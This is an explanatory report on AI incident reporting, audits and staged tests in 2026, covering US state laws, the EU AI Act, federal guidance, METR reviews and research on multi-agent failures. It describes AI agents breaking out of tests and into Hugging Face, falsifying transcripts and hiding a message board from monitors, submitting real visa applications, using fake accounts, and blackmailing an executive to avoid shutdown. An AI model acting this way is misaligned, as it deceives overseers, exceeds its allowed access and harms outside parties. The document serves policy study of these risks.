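In most of the 2026 incidents, AI companies decided for themselves what to tell outsiders and when. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the European Union and China had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI, and that China's rule was about illegal content. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws. These mostly cover deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and no escape by an AI agent has clearly met their standard so far, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

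### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They must report any "critical safety incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the legal definition, which covers four situations:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
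- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

The statute treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The clause on deception is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm.

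A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The code section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It does not require the cause or the remedy. Members of the public can report to the Office through the same channel.

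California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law and lets large developers submit confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. It also protects certain employees from retaliation if they warn of such risks, but it doesn't promise lighter penalties to companies that report promptly. According to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, by the California Office of Emergency Services, the office must also report to the legislature every year from 1 January 2027 on the incidents it has reviewed, though the first report may contain very little.

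New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Legislators originally tied its definition to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates to 27 March 2026, adopts California's definition. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, they must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

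A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Fees on developers will fund the office, which will publish an annual report on AI safety. Companies that violate the Act face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The new office and the state's attorney general both help enforce the Act. The Act doesn't give people harmed by an unreported incident a right to sue, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

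Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta say it has a 72-hour reporting deadline and essentially the same definition. They add that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in didn't count

California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Judging by the wording of the law, this was probably because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below the catastrophic level.

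It is less clear whether the clause on deception applies. OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts and used an internal server as a secret message board. The exception for tests may not apply, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not trying to provoke deception. But the law would also require a material increase in catastrophic risk, which is hard to establish for agents that were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer.

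A shorter deadline would not have changed much, because OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, well within every state's limit. A duty to report the earlier warning signs might have helped more. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to the message board, and on 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the server. With a 72-hour limit, reports on these events would have been due on 30 June and 8 July, before the main attack began on 11 July. Under California's 15-day limit, they would have been due on 12 July, during the attack, and on 20 July, a week after it ended.

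Even the shorter limit would have worked only if somebody at OpenAI had recognised the events as reportable.

### What the European investigation turns on

The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting duties. Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

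A "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses.

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at all, because the attack arguably caused none of the harms listed in the definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. If the break-in falls outside the definition, the AI Office will have a harder time faulting OpenAI for leaving things out of a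 voluntary report.

The answer will affect how much regulators hear about future escapes, but it may not help other developers much. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons across the industry.

Australia, where OpenAI's agents got into a Medicare portal, may go further. Its government has agreed to consider deadlines for reporting misaligned AI behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), this does not yet create a duty to report.

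### Federal definitions of an incident and a near miss

American federal agencies have defined a much wider class of events but do not require anyone to report them. The definitions are in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, the NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA helps protect computer networks and infrastructure. Their guidance uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

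A "control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page does not count. The incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the company.

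A "control near miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This is broader than a near miss in aviation. Agents breaking out of a test without harming anyone would be a near miss by the aviation standard, but it is a full control incident by the federal one. OpenAI's agents therefore caused a control incident as soon as they took over the internal server on 5 July.

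The agencies also separate control incidents, which originate from an AI system, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. The Hugging Face break-in was both. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what looks like a control incident alone. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications.

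After an incident, the agencies want developers to preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the AI agents did, look for root causes and write a report on the response. They also want logs that are hard to tamper with, which seems wise because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts. Developers should strengthen their controls before letting the agents resume work. OpenAI did not strengthen its controls enough after the server takeover.

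Another practice is to give affected outsiders a channel for reporting problems, because automated monitoring misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

The last three of the ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. All ten are voluntary. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which developers test AI models. The agencies left severity scores for future work, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) left evidence collection and the sharing of incident information for future work too.

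### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

The White House had already taken a harder line in early October. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report and remedy rogue behaviour immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as the task force's first action. The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but did not say what the consequences would be.

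The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the task force did not discuss new laws or rules.

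By the task force's meeting on 12 November, officials were suggesting to federal agencies that their standards for acting against companies over cyber incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. They urged the agencies to limit companies' liability for at least 12 months.

Accounts differ on who would benefit. The Chinese financial news site JRJ described the idea as an incentive for AI companies. A summary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) described relief for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) mentioned banks, energy companies and emergency services. The difference matters because a developer that reports its own agent is admitting a failure, while a bank attacked by somebody else's agent is a victim. The task force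 only gave advice, and each agency would have to act on it. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reported that Michael was still working with companies on the reporting protocols.

The arrangement has the same weakness as aviation's first attempt in 1975, when pilots did not want to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which has signalled that it may take legal action against AI companies over unsafe products. The White House has asked staff at NIST's AI centre, which helped write the October guidance, to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Companies could reasonably suspect that whatever they tell one part of the government will reach the others.

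### Public databases and the SAFE proposal

Two large collections of AI incidents are open to everyone. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts public submissions about alleged harm or near harm involving AI and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for incidents.

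Both depend largely on what is already public, so they can't reveal an incident that only the developer knows about. Wei and Heim add that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that most of the AIID's top contributors come from civil society, not industry. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries Wei and Heim studied also had other reporting systems.

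The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, proposed a more private channel in August 2026. Its Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would let participating organisations report failures, mainly security incidents, to one another. Governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official, reviewed the plan in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He is a pilot who once reported himself to ASRS, the aviation reporting system, for entering a corner of restricted airspace after mishearing a controller. He thinks SAFE lacks an equivalent of NASA, a public body with no power to punish and no commercial interest. He would keep the reports confidential but publish the lessons by default. The company whose system failed could correct errors but not decide alone whether to publish.

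A reader replied that aviation has another advantage, because controllers and military radar operators can see aircraft without waiting for a report. Radar data from Washington supports this, showing thousands of close encounters that nobody had reported. AI has only partial substitutes for radar, such as the web-scanning records in which researchers found traces of OpenAI's agents. Accascina answered that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists.

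### How the channels compare with aviation

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems by seven design choices. The table applies them to the main AI channels and to ASRS, and adds a last row on penalties.

| Design choice | ASRS | California and New York | EU AI Act | Federal guidance | AIID and OECD monitor | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mainly accountability | Mainly accountability | Learning | Learning | Learning |
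| Who reports to whom | Aviation staff to NASA | Developers and the public to a state office | Developers to regulators | Developers and testers to NIST, NSA and CISA | Anyone to the AIID; the OECD searches the news | Participants to the exchange |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security | Safety and rights | Safety | Safety and rights | Mainly security |
| Stage reached | Unsafe conditions and near misses | Harm, and some dangerous deception | Harm | Control incidents and near misses, even without harm | Harm; the AIID also takes near misses | Incidents and other findings |
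| Required? | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential; NASA removes it | Known to the state | Known to regulators | Known to the agencies | Often public | Confidential |
| What follows | Alerts and a public database | Annual reports | Possible investigation | Information sharing | Public records | Sharing among participants; some publication |
| Relief from penalties | Yes, for most inadvertent violations | No guarantee | No guarantee | None | Not applicable | None |

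No AI channel has all the main features of ASRS: an independent public body that receives reports, coverage of near misses, protection for the reporter and published lessons. The mandatory channels leave out most near misses, and the voluntary ones cannot offer relief from penalties.

Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need to build separate reporting systems for learning and accountability. Systems that aim at both are rare because people who fear a fine will not volunteer information. Wei and Heim also favour collecting reports from many kinds of people. The FAA, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Coverage can be very good, at least for events that leave evidence. One study estimated that the agency's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

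AI incident reporting now depends mostly on companies, whose lawyers may want to review a report before the company releases it. A channel for individual engineers would be closer to ASRS. An engineer on call at OpenAI on 27 June could have used one to describe the message board, even though the evaluation continued.

### What GovAI would change

GovAI recommends seven changes to state and European rules:

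- Require developers to report near misses.
- Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Try out safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
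- Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons with the industry.

Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which waited a week to learn whose agents had attacked it. I think the last recommendation matters most. Controllers in Washington and participants in Britain's pandemic exercises had already identified serious problems, but nobody made sure the responsible officials fixed them. California's law does not require a report to mention a remedy, so the state would have little to follow up on.

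### Should honest reporters get legal protection?

A useful report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that the same details would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. For example, the main American computer crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, and Fischer and Presta think this leaves no clear culprit when an agent acts by itself. A candid report might identify one if it showed that managers knew their agents were breaking into websites and let them continue.

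Safe harbours are meant to solve this problem, but they could also protect negligent companies. The reader who replied to Accascina thought lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get, especially after so many escapes in one summer.

The limits on aviation's penalty waiver address part of this objection. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, and a pilot can benefit from it only about once in five years. On similar terms, a developer might get relief for its first escape but not for its nineteenth. Deciding what counts as inadvertent would be harder. For example, nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but staff chose to continue the evaluation after an alert.

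A ban on using reports as evidence, which Reynard thought was essential to ASRS, seems a better starting point than a waiver. Regulators could still punish a negligent company if they proved their case from its logs or the victim's records. However, aviation's ban applies only to FAA enforcement. AI companies also worry about private lawsuits, so legislators would have to decide whether a ban should cover those too.

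### Too many reports

Reporting near misses could produce more material than anyone can read. Sidhu and colleagues warn that frequent automated alerts already create a lot of work for the people who check them. If OpenAI and Anthropic sent a central body 20,000 of the episodes they were reviewing in September, and an analyst spent half an hour on each, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about a year for six people.

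This is manageable, since ASRS already receives more than 10,000 reports a month. But the number could grow quickly as companies run more agents, and some incidents would take weeks to investigate. A severity threshold would reduce the work, but it might filter out something like the agents' message board.

It is also unclear whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, a question Sidhu and colleagues raise. The faulty test environments at Irregular, the contractor, led to break-ins involving several developers' models. Analysts who merged these break-ins into one record would have less to read but might not see how many companies had the same problem.

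## Peer review and outside audits of AI companies

Incident reports contain only what somebody noticed and chose to write down. The nuclear industry addressed this limit by having INPO reviewers visit each plant, watch crews at work, score the plant and return about two years later. No organisation does all of this for AI companies, although the industry and the US government have set up parts of such a system.

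### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. By April 2026, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI was a member, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

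Thomas notes that the Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government supervision. INPO doesn't have those either, but it inspects its members and checks whether they have followed its recommendations.

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

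Known problems went unrepaired in Washington and in Britain's pandemic planning. Board oversight could prevent this, but the Accord creates no legal duties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. According to the Accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

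The Accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on dates in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
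| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that signs a contract on 31 December will have kept its promise even if the auditor doesn't start work until the summer.

### What the auditors can see and publish

So far this depends on what each company agrees with its auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, leave the biggest risks out of the audit and receive a favourable report. Another auditor adds in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that careless firms can undercut careful ones. Both work for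 companies that sell audits and might gain from stricter rules, but their concern is reasonable.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The company reasons that some evidence would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so outsiders should examine it in private and publish their conclusions.

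METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was an early test of outside audits. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

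METR had the right to disclose the removals and listed, in general terms, what it could not discuss. It also said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement about evidence that another expert might have interpreted differently.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review is the closest thing AI has had to a peer review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

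The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They began it before the company offered employee-like access. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they disagreed about the reason, crediting mainly the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

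If the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do much harm, it could rise with the next model even if the safeguards stay the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly in larger models, and that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test) might be more common than it seems. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test can get the same result as a safe one. The company also had Claude review the risk assessment, which is a form of delegation to AI.

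METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports at least three times in 2026. It published the first review in May (METR, 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November.

| Review | Risk examined | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | AI automating research | The report and other private material | Original review: the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk |
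| October | Misalignment | The internal report only | Risk probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November | AI automating research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

METR did not simply endorse Anthropic's case in any of the three, which is some evidence against the charge in Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR is too close to the company. The charge has a basis, since METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. INPO isn't independent of its industry either, because its board consists largely of its members' chief executives.

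Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and has no authority over Anthropic except what Anthropic gives it. These objections are harder to answer. INPO sends a much larger team to review a single plant, and a bad score can raise the owner's insurance costs. If Anthropic ignored METR's advice or ended its access, METR could do little except tell the public.

METR's staff are also not peers in INPO's sense, because they don't run a frontier company. They can still compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally.

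### Proposals for stronger oversight

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studies aviation and nuclear power, because safety is vital in both and industry bodies have played a key part in improving it. It draws four lessons from each, and concludes that industry bodies such as the Forum can reduce risk by using the companies' own expertise. Five of its seven recommendations are for these bodies and two are for national regulators.

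*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed plan, in which auditors examine a whole company, including its training processes, internal use of AI, governance records and use of computing power, and interview staff. The paper argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because a model that the company never releases can still cause harm. The 2026 escapes support this, since many of the agents were in tests or training.

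The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

- AAL-1 (AI Assurance Level 1) matches the best practice as of January 2026. It is the proposed starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation. The leading companies should reach it soon.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

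Even a good audit of an AI company may go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A serious incident would trigger a new review. Brundage and colleagues would also make auditors disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs. A new body would oversee the auditors, much as one already oversees the auditors of American public companies.

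Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, so they have both experience of the subject and a stake in it. Their plan would give outsiders much better information, but it wouldn't by itself force a company to act on a bad result.

Thomas, a Harvard law student, proposes an industry body to oversee frontier AI developers, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency. Congress would require frontier developers to join the Frontier Model Forum and create an agency to supervise it. The board would include both company representatives and independent directors, and staff on loan from the companies would help write the audit rules.

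If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, for example, its developer would have to complete further tests before releasing it. If the developer skipped them, the Forum could fine it or suspend the model. The agency could overrule the Forum. Small changes to the tests could take effect immediately, whereas legislation is too slow to keep up with new models.

The obvious danger is that companies would write weak rules for themselves. Thomas admits that financial self-regulation has had scandals, including Bernard Madoff's fraud. He thinks a dozen AI companies would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, though each would have far more political influence.

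### Would the nuclear bargain work for AI?

Reactor owners accepted INPO partly because another company's accident could ruin them. AI companies have felt a mild version of this pressure. Mascellino links the Accord's wording on models that hack into other systems to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, yet all six signatories accepted it. However, they only had to make a voluntary promise. A serious AI disaster might turn the public against the whole industry, but after a smaller one, customers could move to a competitor.

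In 1979, most American utilities had a local monopoly, so they had less to gain from one another's failures than AI companies do now. INPO survived the market reforms that began in 1999, which suggests that competition need not destroy peer review. But the reactors' new owners joined a system that already existed, whereas AI companies would have to create one while competing.

AI companies also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, under which reactor owners help pay for one another's accidents. Ordinary liability is a weak substitute. Thomas argues that a company will discount the cost of a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, because it can't pay more than it has. Still, the lack of shared liability may matter less than it seems, since fear for the nuclear industry's future probably did more to keep utilities in INPO.

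Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle. A maintenance manager who visits another reactor may learn a better way to maintain pumps, and the host loses little, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might find out how to train better models. Anthropic removed material from METR's report to keep competitors from learning such things. This secrecy has a safety reason as well as a commercial one, because helping competitors move faster could leave everyone less time to make models safe.

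Much of what companies needed to learn in 2026 was less sensitive. Irregular's test machines were connected to the internet when they should not have been, and OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. Visitors from other companies could review network settings and practise responding to alerts without seeing how anyone trains a model. For more sensitive matters, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors read the material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, and that boards and sometimes regulators receive the full report.

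Under that arrangement a company's competitors would still see only the public version. INPO also keeps its reports from the public, but it turns their lessons into recommendations for all its members, a task the Accord's auditors don't have. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to discuss standards and best practice, and if the auditors' findings reach those meetings, they could spread the lessons from the audits.

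The comparison with nuclear power is least promising on enforcement. The NRC could close the Peach Bottom plant when years of bad reviews had not been enough, but the Accord gives no agency the power to stop an AI company that fails its audit or refuses to fix problems.

### Why a company may not act on what it learns

Suppose a company discovers that it has delegated too much to AI and should restore human checks. If the checks slow it down and its competitors don't adopt them, it may lose customers and investors. The example below uses invented figures for two companies' profits, minus the expected cost of accidents.

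| | Competitor keeps human checks | Competitor drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps human checks | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Company drops them | $13 billion | $7 billion |

Each company earns $3 billion more by dropping the checks, whatever its competitor does. Both therefore drop them and earn $7 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had kept them.

Suppose both companies learn from an incident elsewhere that accidents will cost a company without checks $2 billion more than they had thought. The payoffs in the bottom row fall to $11 billion and $5 billion, but dropping the checks still pays $1 billion more in either case. Neither company has a reason to change alone, even though both have learned the lesson correctly. The lesson does make a rule easier to enforce, because the penalty now needs to be just over $1 billion instead of just over $3 billion.

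If accidents harm the company itself enough, it will restore the checks even if no rule requires it, like the lenders that tightened their procedures after a competitor went bankrupt. It has less reason to do so when most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

Thomas gives two real examples of this pressure. OpenAI shortened its safety testing before releases, and Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He concludes that competition left Anthropic no choice, which is too strong. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 and Anthropic cut off internet access for its internal evaluations, without waiting for their competitors to do the same. But both companies had just suffered embarrassing incidents, and a pause sets a company back less than a permanent change does.

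The companies could agree to restore the checks, but competition law makes this risky. A joint promise to delay new models can look like a cartel's agreement to restrict supply, and the suspicion is sometimes justified, because established companies could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Warning one another about a faulty test environment is much easier to defend, because it doesn't limit what anyone sells.

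Thomas proposes that Congress authorise the coordination and that a public agency supervise it, as with FINRA. Outsiders could then object to a rule that mainly protected the companies that wrote it. He thinks the rules would not keep many newcomers out, because compliance would add little to the billions that a frontier model already costs.

A law of this kind would put American companies under the same rules, but Congress could not force a developer that operates entirely abroad to join. The nuclear industry had the same difficulty outside the United States, where WANO originally reviewed plants only when their operators asked.

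## Staged tests and exercises with AI systems

An audit can show how a company runs its AI systems today, but not what those systems would do in a situation that hasn't come up yet. Researchers can stage such situations, either by putting AI systems into invented predicaments and recording what the systems do, or by having people act out decisions about AI, as officials did in nuclear war games.

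### Blackmail in an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

Anthropic tested 16 models in several such scenarios. According to the study's text, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer in the test showed at least some willingness to do things like blackmail or corporate espionage.

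These rates don't measure how often an AI assistant would blackmail someone in a real office, because the researchers set up the scenarios so that a model needed to do harm to pursue its goals. But the study showed that models that normally refuse harmful requests may still choose to do harm under pressure, which nobody could have learned from ordinary use at the time.

Newer models have not improved steadily. After AISI's agents acted against real people in July 2026, AISI and Anthropic each investigated, and both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested.

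### Safe agents in less safe teams

Companies increasingly give work to teams of AI agents, but developers mostly test agents one at a time. Two studies from autumn 2026 examined whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a team.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All nine agents ran on the same model. The job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

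No agent could meet both goals, so each had to choose between saving money and saving lives. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would therefore cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient across all 100, even if the program treated no one by mistake.

The teams' programs missed far more patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. But when the task was building a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one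 agent, or even by testing the same team on another task.

Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the work, a pattern psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they noticed it. Together, these three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap on the sepsis task.

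Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to repair the teams. The table compares each change with the ordinary team across all five models.

| Change | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the team with a single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Add a group chat | 13 (possibly chance) | 74% |
| Make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program | 26 | 76% |
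| Have the manager write a safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Combine the safety lead and the specification | 32 | 62% |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Giving one agent both the duty and the power to fix the whole program worked much better. Britain's health department had a similar problem after Exercise Alice, when it made nobody responsible for the agreed actions.

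The explanation is less certain than the gap. Another AI model judged from the transcripts who had noticed or ignored a problem. It had to quote evidence, but it knew how each run had ended, which may have biased it towards finding negligence in runs that ended badly. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study used only Anthropic's models.

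### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person but had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a single coordinator, which handled everyone's requests, to a team of agents that could message one another. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

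| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding software fixes to a release | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person asked for something specific, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

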